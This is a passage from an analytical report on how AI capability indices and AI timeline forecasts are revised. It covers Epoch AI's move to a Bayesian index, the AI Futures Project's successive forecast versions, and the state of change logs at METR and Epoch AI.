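Between the second and third vintages, the scores of the ten models that ranked highest in the second, excluding GPT-5, changed by only 0.7 points on average, and none changed by more than 1.3. These changes reversed the order of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been less than a point apart. GPT-5.2's interval in the second vintage, 148.95 to 156.95, was already consistent with either order.

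The scores of weak models changed more. Dolly 2.0, a small model from 2023, rose from 81.86 to 88.80. Such models have results mainly on old tests, and their scores are far from both anchors.

### The Bayesian model of November 2026

Until November, Epoch AI calculated its intervals with a bootstrap, as METR does, recomputing the index on 500 resampled datasets. This could produce odd intervals for some models. In the September data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.82 with an interval from 140.52 to 157.77, which put its upper limit nearly 8 points above GPT-5's score.

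The new calculation starts from very loose assumptions about each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, then narrows them using the benchmark results. It produces thousands of complete sets of values that are plausible given the data. A model's score is its average capability across those sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date, developer or computing power, so the index doesn't build in the upward trend that people use it to measure.

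Real scores scatter around the curve, and the calculation estimates the amount of scatter for each benchmark. It models the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If σ is a benchmark's typical scatter at an expected score of 50%, the scatter at an expected score μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). For example, if σ is 10 percentage points, the scatter at an expected score of 95% is about 4 points.

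Epoch AI converts each plausible set to the published scale separately, always placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither anchor has an interval. This was also true under the old method. Uncertainty about the anchors shows up in the intervals of the other models, which tend to be wider further from the anchors. In the September data, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to the upper anchor, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which is 12 points above that anchor.

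Much of this uncertainty is common to the scores of two strong models. If GPT-5's true position is lower than the estimate, both scores are wrong in the same direction, so the comparison between them is affected much less than either score. Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor test of which model is better. The new method compares the models directly by calculating the share of plausible sets in which one beats the other.

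Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 169, and Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. If the errors in these two scores were independent and as large as those for similar models in September, a 3-point gap would give Astra only about an 89% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. Shared errors probably explain part of the difference between 89% and 99%, though the new method may also have narrowed the intervals.

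The switch moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is less than a month of progress at the current pace, so the recent trend should still hold. Scores for weaker models changed much more. Epoch AI's *Baichuan2-13B* gives that model a score of 92, more than 10 points below its September value and only just inside the September interval. This score almost certainly postdates the switch, because the best score on the same scale is 173 and no model had passed 169 before Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in November. Mistral 7B, listed beside Baichuan2-13B, fell from 111.79 to 103, slightly below its September interval.

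New benchmarks may have caused part of those falls, and the published scores don't separate their effect from that of the method. Progress since early 2023, measured from the weakest models, now looks steeper than it did in September, though the AI models are the same.

### Perfect scores and the clipping objection

The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, but real models get both. Epoch AI therefore clips scores before the calculation, changing those above 99.9% to 99.9% and those below 0.1% to 0.1%. A week after Epoch AI announced the new method, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit affects the results.

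The mathematics supports the concern, because the beta distribution depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100%. That logarithm is −4.6 for a score of 99%, −6.9 for 99.9% and −9.2 for 99.99%, so these scores affect the calculation very differently, although no ordinary benchmark could distinguish them. On a test of 50 questions, for example, the next possible score below 100% is 98%. If the calculation instead minimised the squared differences between expected and actual scores, changing 100% to 99.9% would make almost no difference.

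By a rough calculation, the choice of limit could shift a model's estimated capability by several points. Suppose a model gets a perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a typical scatter of 10 percentage points, the central value in Epoch AI's starting assumptions. The capability that best fits that result alone is 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the limit is 99%, 21 points above with Epoch AI's limit of 99.9%, and 23 points above if it is 99.99%.

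A model's other results dilute the effect. Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range where a benchmark is most informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a deliberately simple model in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. But once a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including the perfect ones. The strongest models, which are the ones readers care about, have the most perfect scores. The lower limit could similarly affect weak models that score zero on hard tests, and may have contributed to the fall of Baichuan2-13B.

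Tim H's post has no replies on LessWrong, and Epoch AI's description of its method gives the limits it uses but no results for other limits. The 1-point average change doesn't answer the objection, because it compares the old and new methods at a single limit. Epoch AI could settle the matter by refitting the index with limits of 99% and 99.99% and publishing how far each leading model moves. Outsiders could try this too, since the code for the index is public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. If the leading models moved by more than about a point, a limit based on the number of questions in each benchmark would be easier to defend than one limit for all benchmarks.

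### What readers can compare across versions

Changing the anchors doesn't change the ranks, because converting the raw values preserves their order. New data can change the ranks, as happened with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. A rank is fairly safe when the gap is several points and doubtful when it is one. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, and under the new method Astra had a 72% chance of being ahead. Those two statements are compatible, and a headline saying that Astra had overtaken Opus would be wrong.

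Within one version of the index, a gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of answering a question correctly by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever on the scale the gain falls. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* denies that equal steps on the index correspond to equal steps in capability, and argues that the index and METR's chart are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. The objection is partly right, since the equal steps come from the assumed curve. It weakens the claim that progress since 2023 has followed a straight line more than it weakens comparisons between two neighbouring models.

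Gaps from different versions are harder to compare. For strong models, evidence from the last three versions suggests allowing a point or two for the change of version. For models weaker than GPT-4, even a 10-point difference may come from the method.

Slopes need the most care to compare. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, while the September 2026 analysis gives 6 and 14. The early rates differ because the first analysis used data back to December 2021 and split the period at a date, whereas the second started in 2023 and compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with earlier models.

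The ratio between two slopes from the same version is more comparable after a refit than the slopes themselves, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same amount. The two analyses give ratios of 1.9 and 2.3, which both support the claim that progress roughly doubled in pace, but they don't show that the speedup grew from one analysis to the next.

### Overlap periods, frozen vintages and new anchors

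When a producer changes its method, it can publish the old and new series side by side for a time. The most useful comparison has three calculations, all made on the day of the switch: the old method on the old data, the old method on the new data, and the new method on the new data. The difference between the first two is the effect of the new data, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the new method. Epoch AI's 1-point average change is a short summary of this kind of comparison. A table of every model, including the weak ones, would have shown that the change was concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

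The old and new methods should overlap for a while, because they can agree on old models and differ on new ones. The reasoning models in the September trend set 13 records in 21 months, so six months of overlap would cover three or four records. The main drawback is that each model has two scores during the overlap, and people may quote whichever suits them. Labelling one series as official would limit that. METR's stitched long-run series joins old and new values into one line, which is easier to read, but anyone who sees only the line can't tell where the values were joined.

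Keeping a frozen copy of an old version takes less work. The September file made all the comparisons in the table above possible without anyone at Epoch AI having to plan for them. But the list of included benchmarks always reflects the current calculation, so it can't show which benchmarks an older score was based on.

Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive. Newer anchors would be closer to the best models' scores, but they would also build current estimation errors into the scale. Suppose Epoch AI dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an anchor and fixed Claude Fable 5 at its September score of 162.48. That score's interval ran from 159.33 to 165.76, so the real gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5 on the old scale could be a quarter smaller or larger than the fixed gap. Every slope later measured on the new scale would carry that error.

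Tying the new scale to the average position of ten or more well-tested models would be safer, because a surprising result for one of them would move the scale much less than a surprising result for GPT-5 does now. But no single model would then have a memorable round score, which is much of the appeal of 130 and 150.

Readers can avoid confusing scores from different versions of the index by quoting the version with the score, for example "Claude Fable 5, 162.5, index data of 1 September 2026, before the Bayesian method". Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves on the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has changed its method or benchmarks. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, whoever settles the market may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Traders are therefore betting partly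 on Epoch AI's next refit. They could avoid this if the question named a version and Epoch AI kept that version running until the end of the year.

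## How the AI Futures Project records changes in its forecasts

METR and Epoch AI can retest an AI system when they doubt one of their numbers, but the AI Futures Project can't retest a forecast. Readers who want to judge a changed date need the forecasters' reasons and the earlier versions. The project has published five main versions of its forecasts since April 2025. Its forecast dates moved later by years during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

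### How the calculation produces a date

The forecasts concern a few milestones. An Automated Coder could replace a leading AI company's programmers. A Superhuman AI Researcher could also replace its human researchers, and matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. TED-AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the forecasters use it as their definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2025 they used a more demanding coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder, which would be as productive as a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best programmer and working 30 times as fast.

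The forecasters described their current method in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It started from METR's 80% time horizon. Each forecaster estimated how fast the horizon was doubling and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. If the doubling time never changed, that would be enough:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

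The forecasting model departs from this straight trend in three ways. Growth in computing power and staff may slow as companies run short of chips, energy or money. AI that helps with research speeds up later progress. Each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values to produce a distribution of dates.

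Each forecaster then adjusts the simulation results by judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. One version of the forecast can therefore contain several dates for the same event: the median of the simulations, the result of a single run with every parameter at its median, and each forecaster's own median.

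The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has 33 parameters, many of them guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight and gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. A smaller model is easier to audit when its output changes, but the project prefers to include more factors because its forecasters would otherwise adjust for them by intuition, and nobody could check that reasoning.

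| Version | What prompted it | How far the dates moved | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Publication of *AI 2027* | First version | – |
| December 2025 | A rebuilt forecasting model | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later | Modelling |
| April 2026 | METR's new series and new AI models | Automated Coder about 1.5 years earlier | Evidence, modelling and judgement, not separated |
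| August 2026 | Two new methods | Automated Coder about half a year earlier | Mostly modelling |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher a year or more earlier | Evidence |

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* has a Superhuman Coder arriving in March 2027, earlier than its authors' medians, 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. Two calculations published with the scenario, both using Lifland's parameters, gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028.

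In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of those calculations. titotal objected to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, to which the forecasters gave a weight of about 45%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, even if it starts at a nanosecond. titotal found no good support for that curve in data or theory, and drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data. On one, the milestone was less than a year away, and on another it never came.

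titotal also ran the forecasting model backwards. It implied that AI's help had made progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put the effect at 3 to 30%.

The forecasters acknowledged in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the mismatch came largely from a bug. Fixing it delayed the median by nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

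The forecasters argued, fairly, that changes like this are normal in a young field and that 30% was still a large probability for such an event. But the median moved by 27 months without any news about AI, and the published distribution did not allow for mistakes in the code. Lifland had allowed for them informally by choosing a personal median later than either calculation.

The forecasters defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI able to manage very long projects needs few new skills to manage even longer ones. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems learn from examples and there are fewer examples of long tasks. Kokotajlo calculated in December that using a plain exponential trend instead would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if horizons kept doubling every four months.

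titotal and Lifland also disagreed about what such models are for. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it. Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Someone who starts law school is betting that AGI won't soon make the degree worthless, even if they never make an explicit forecast.

The episode also revealed two faults in record-keeping. Lifland had put a revised forecast on the website without announcing it, and apologised after titotal noticed. An archived copy of the earlier text survived, so this was not quite a silent revision. The best-known chart from *AI 2027* also showed a simplified curve, which Lifland had meant to replace before the deadline, rather than a run of the forecasting model. Long after the critique, the forecasters found that a bug made the curve rise too fast in 2025. They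 published a revised chart that kept the original curve, added real runs and noted the edit.

### December 2025: a delay that came from modelling

The new model, published on 30 December, put full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the old one. With Lifland's parameters at their medians, the old model gave January 2027 with accelerating horizons and September 2028 without. The new model gave December 2031. To make the comparison fair, the forecasters ran the new model for both the old milestone, the Superhuman Coder, and the new one.

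They also split the five-year difference by cause.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a limit on progress | 1 year |

The largest item in the five-year change partly corrected an error. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, progress would stay twice as fast forever, but in practice new ideas become harder to find. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from an observation about AI, that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. The forecasters said that modelling had changed their views more than evidence had.

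No other version of the forecast has such a useful breakdown. A reader who trusted the original model's treatment of research speedups could subtract two years to see what remained. The forecasters also corrected a figure on 8 January and added a dated note, but they wrote only that the Superhuman Coder had moved "back slightly", without giving the old date.

### January 2026: what the newspapers reported

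The press soon covered the new model as a retreat. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Inc reported that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing the date, and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal exactly how long was left. The Independent and the Washington Post also covered the new model.

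The AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which described three kinds of error in the articles. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of a milestone in 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with the date from a single run of the new model, and the Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Most treated the date on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site was using Lifland's parameters, as a note in a corner of the page stated.

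Each of these figures answers a different question.

| Figure | Date |
|---|---|
| Most likely year for AGI, April 2025 | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, April 2025 | 2028 |
| Lifland's median for AGI, April 2025 | 2031 |
| New model's single run for a Superhuman Coder, Lifland's parameters | December 2031 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, January 2026 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AGI, January 2026 | January 2035 |

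If 2028 means the middle of 2028, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half. Comparing 2027 with December 2031 gives a delay of nearly five years, but that compares a mode with a model run, one person's view with another's parameters, and AGI with a coding milestone. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but wrong about how far it had moved and how certain it had been before.

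A press article titled *Forecast* had similar problems. It gave February 2032 for the Superhuman Coder, close to the single-run date, and credited the model to LessWrong, a forum where the forecasters also post.

The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new most likely year. They wrote to the publications' contact addresses, and the only one that answered denied any error. They also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters, so that the headline date would match the forecast of the person journalists usually quote. That prevents one mistake, but a reader who cites "the model's forecast" is still citing a result based on one person's guesses.

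The clarification later gained a note at the top pointing to the April 2026 update. In September, however, the "latest forecasts" link in the foreword of *AI 2027* still led to the January 2026 version of Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecasts, although two newer ones had appeared. The link contains a date and the page behind it stays the same, which is ideal for a citation but unsuitable for a link to the latest version.

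### April 2026: four reasons for one move

On 2 April Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons:

- They switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1.
- They added newly tested AI models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
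- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

They didn't say how much each reason contributed, but the simple formula gives a rough idea. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a three-year horizon is 12.3 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 10.7. Kokotajlo's old values give a wait of 12.3 × 5.5, or 68 months, and his new ones give 10.7 × 4, or 43 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 16 to 19 months of the 25-month difference, depending on which value changes first.

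Much of that shorter doubling time may have come from METR's change of method. METR's figure fell from about 5.4 months to 4.3 in January, with almost the same AI models behind it. Copying those figures alone would have produced three quarters of Kokotajlo's change in doubling time and about half of the total change in the formula's result. METR's new series is probably better, so following it was reasonable. But the forecasters summed up the update by saying that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected in recent months, which was probably only part of the reason.

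Claude Opus 4.6 also counted three times, as a new data point, as support for the faster doubling time, and as the reason for lowering the requirement. Each use is defensible alone, but an error in METR's very uncertain result for the model would have affected all three.

### August 2026: uplift and revenue

By August the forecasters had lost some faith in time horizons, mainly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of estimating when it would arrive. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

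time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo guessed a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the required uplift would then take log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings, which is 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a typical value of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a value as low as 1.04, which would push the date back to spring 2030. Kokotajlo treated that value as roughly a lower bound.

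The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak support for the dates, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three methods. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they could have been unconsciously biased.

Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, with a 90th percentile of April 2030. Lifland's median moved from mid-2030 to January 2030, with a 90th percentile of October 2070. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

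The August version also changed what the dates mean. Since then, forecasters have given dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as technology allows, with no government slowdown. Earlier versions were unclear about this, and some forecasters were already assuming it. Forecasters who had allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

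### November 2026: a surprise the model had nearly ruled out

The next version followed five days after METR's report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks on the study. METR found that Anthropic's internal score, which combines many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup, and redacted some of the supporting evidence.

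Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speedup of 1.7 due to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The same calculation gives only 1.24 if it starts from 1.3, the lowest value METR said wouldn't surprise it. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive set, their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November.

They responded with several calculations for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

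- Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speedup that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the existing forecasting model that show a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 gives February 2027.

The last method is the most sophisticated and probably the least reliable. It discards runs that disagree with an observation, which is a standard way to learn from the observation if the model is sound. But an event with a probability under 4% seems to have happened, which makes the model suspect. The forecasters also doubted the model, and listed possible explanations without settling on one. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the model in this way, though they do depend on METR's estimate or on reports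 from Anthropic.

All of the forecasters settled on 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update showed that old figure beside the new one for the same milestone, near the top, and the Chinese article repeated the comparison correctly. Newspapers had no such comparison to draw on in January.

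Other forecasters changed their estimates at the same time, including the researcher Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and many sceptics (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). When people all change their minds after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### Testing a forecaster with old versions

A record of past versions lets outsiders apply Augenblick and Rabin's test even before the event happens. The test compares the squared changes in a forecast with the fall in its uncertainty. If a coherent forecaster gives an event probability p now and q in the next version, q must equal p on average, because a forecaster who already expects to give a higher probability next month should raise the current one.

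The expected squared move, the average of (q − p)², therefore equals the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), is the same. For a single revision, the squared move minus the fall in uncertainty is (q − p)(1 − 2p). This excess is positive when the forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, and it averages zero for a coherent forecaster.

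Here is an invented series for the probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028.

| Version | Probability | Squared move | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – | 0.2100 | – |
| 2 | 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.0400 | 0.2275 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.0100 | 0.2475 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.0900 | 0.1875 | +0.03 |

The squared moves add up to 0.1625, about seven times what the 0.0225 fall in uncertainty seems to justify. The forecaster looks to have overreacted.

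The total excess could easily be due to chance. If each of the four excesses were equally likely to be positive or negative, the total would be 0.14 or more in 5 of the 16 possible combinations. A forecaster who kept overreacting at this rate would need about 20 versions before the excess was two standard errors above zero. At four versions a year, that would take five years, and by then the event would probably have happened or failed to happen. Asking about several milestones helps less than it might seem, because one report moves the forecasts for all of them together.

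A large single change in a forecast is also less suspicious than it looks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Up to half of sound forecasts that start at 15% can reach 30% at some point, because if 30% of that half come true, they account for all of the 15% that should. The change also raised the forecast's uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), from 0.13 to about 0.21, as any move closer to 50% does.

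The project's history contains some evidence of the opposite fault, reacting too little. The AI Futures Project reconstructed Lifland's medians for AGI as 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. All five moves were in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in 16, so the pattern is only suggestive. Kokotajlo's medians moved later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier in each of the 2026 versions.

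These figures are medians, which are poorly suited to the test, and the early ones are rough. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070, for example, is a guess based on an old answer of 30% by 2040. Some of the reasons for the changes are also missing. Lifland wrote of the move to 2038, "I forget exactly why I updated". The newer record is better because the website has separate dated pages for the forecasts of 26 January, 2 April and 16 August 2026. Anyone can use the distributions on those pages to calculate the probability of a milestone by a fixed date and start a proper series of those probabilities.

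### Grading predictions that have come due

Forecasters can also grade predictions whose dates have passed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning exactly on pace, and they put the overall figure at about 0.65.

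That figure depends on how the grades are combined and which version of a prediction is graded. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve in the published chart. The forecasters could report both numbers only because they had kept both curves.

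The pace of progress relative to the scenario implies new dates for its events. The scenario started in April 2025 and had AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

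The grade has since changed. A note near the top of the page now gives a preliminary figure of about 75% as of July 2026, directly below the original 65%. A reader who cited 65% in March can still find that figure and see that it has been superseded. The note gives more data as the reason but doesn't list the grades that changed. In August the forecasters dropped some of the older predictions from the comparison and gave a range of 70 to 90%, so part of the rise from 65% comes from a change in what they were grading.

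The blog Second Thoughts published an objection to the overall grade of 65%. The objection was that the grade mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world, while coding uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted. A reply, apparently from the graders' side, noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also explained that uplift looked so far behind mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. Uplift is more relevant than data centres to forecasting automated research, so the objection has some force, and the separate grades are more informative than the average.

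On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra then restated the January forecast in a published follow-up, called it much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

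By November the best AI models could finish tasks that take people about 40 hours. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. The January forecast may have been too low and the March revision too high, although METR's November tasks are different and the year isn't over. Cotra made the January forecast two weeks before METR released Time Horizon 1.1, so whoever grades it will have to decide which version of the time horizon it refers to.

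## Change logs, provenance and version numbers

Anyone grading Cotra's January forecast will need METR's numbers as they stood on 14 January 2026. Readers checking an old citation, or whether a conclusion survives a revision, need similar information. For any number that has changed, they all need the old value, the size of the change and the reason for it. METR and Epoch AI both keep change logs, but the logs differ a lot in how much of this they provide.

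### Three logs compared

The log on METR's time-horizon page is mostly a list of newly tested models. It lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max twice, on 19 November 2025 and 3 February 2026. The second entry probably marks new results on the tasks METR had released five days earlier, but neither entry gives a value or a reason. Eleven of the 17 entries are dated before 6 February 2026, the day the page went live. METR must have moved them from elsewhere or written them later, and a log assembled afterwards can have gaps.

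METR supplies much of the missing information elsewhere. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its January announcement, explains the new tasks and software, and the data for both versions are in a public repository. METR also listed three recent models it hadn't measured (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) on its time-horizon page, which is similar to a Cochrane status notice.

Readers still have to find out that something has changed. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on LessWrong, was written by someone who had only just noticed the January release and thought other AI news had overshadowed it. A log entry wouldn't have helped this person, who wasn't looking at the log, but an email to subscribers might have.

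Epoch AI's database of AI models grows every week, but its change log had only three entries as of May 2026. The entries describe changes to documentation and layout, such as a new column order, and none gives the old and new values for any record. The May 2025 entry also includes a change to the formula for training power draw, made to allow for models trained before modern data centres. This probably changed some values, but Epoch AI did not list those models or the size of the effect.

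Someone who quoted a model's training compute from this database in 2024 therefore can't learn from the log whether Epoch AI has revised the figure. That is a serious gap in a dataset that policymakers and journalists use, and it would be easy to close. A script could compare each week's file with the previous one and list every changed cell. Staff would only need to add reasons for changes above a certain size.

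The newest of the three records belongs to Epoch AI's AI Chip Users hub, which estimates how much computing power the largest AI developers use. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. The change log in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has one entry, the initial release of 3 September 2026, so we can't yet tell how Epoch AI will record revisions. But Epoch AI publishes every intermediate quantity behind the estimates, which should make later changes much easier to trace.

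Even this hub gives two versions of one interval. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million in one place and 1.24 to 2.17 million in another. The estimate comes from random sampling, so the two intervals are probably from separate runs of the same calculation. The difference itself doesn't matter, but someone who quotes the second interval could seem to have misquoted the first. Epoch AI could avoid this by rounding to 1.2 and 2.2 million or by labelling each run.

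| Record | Can readers recover the old value? | Is there a reason? | Is there a size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's new tasks and software, January 2026 | Yes, METR still offers both versions | Yes, in a separate announcement | Yes, for the re-estimated models |
| METR's correction, March 2026 | Only by working through data and code | One line, then a fuller note 17 days later | Only a range |
| Epoch AI's models database | Only if someone kept a copy | For changes of definition and layout | No |
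| AI Chip Users hub | No revision yet | No revision yet | No revision yet |

METR documented its planned change well but its correction much less well. Readers need the better record for the correction, because that change made earlier quotations wrong.

### Snapshots and permanent identifiers

A number that can change needs both the date it describes and the date its producer published it. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI describes 31 December 2025, and Epoch AI published it in September 2026. If Epoch AI revises the figure in 2027, only the publication date will change, so a citation that gives just "2025" doesn't identify the version.

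The simplest way to keep the second date is to save a snapshot, a copy of the whole dataset as it stood on one day. Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute inside and outside China using a snapshot of 2,361 models, which it dated 7 January 2025. The database has since passed 3,700 models, and some of the additions are probably older models that Epoch AI hadn't yet found. Repeating the analysis on today's data could therefore give different growth rates for the same years, even if nobody had made a mistake.

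The 7 January snapshot wasn't quite enough to reproduce the result because it had no compute figures for some important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI inferred values for 11 of these models from benchmark scores but left those values out of the public dataset as too speculative. It reported that they made no noticeable difference to the main result.

The choice of trend line made more difference. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, the compute of leading Chinese models grows 2.9-fold a year. The fit that did best on Epoch AI's main statistical criterion alone gives 3.5-fold, at which Chinese developers would reach other developers' current level in about a year and a half instead of two. To reproduce the published figure, a reader therefore needs the data, the 11 extra values and the code, which Epoch AI has published.

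Several existing services keep versions separate. The preprint server arXiv numbers each revision of a paper and keeps the earlier ones, but a link without a version number leads to the newest, so a careful citation includes the number. Zenodo, a repository for research data, gives each version of a dataset its own DOI, plus one that always leads to the latest version. The AI Futures Project needed both kinds of link when *AI 2027* kept sending readers to a superseded forecast. Git identifies each saved state of a code repository by a string computed from its contents, so quoting the string specifies every line of the code. The owner can still delete the repository, which is a good reason to deposit a copy in an archive.

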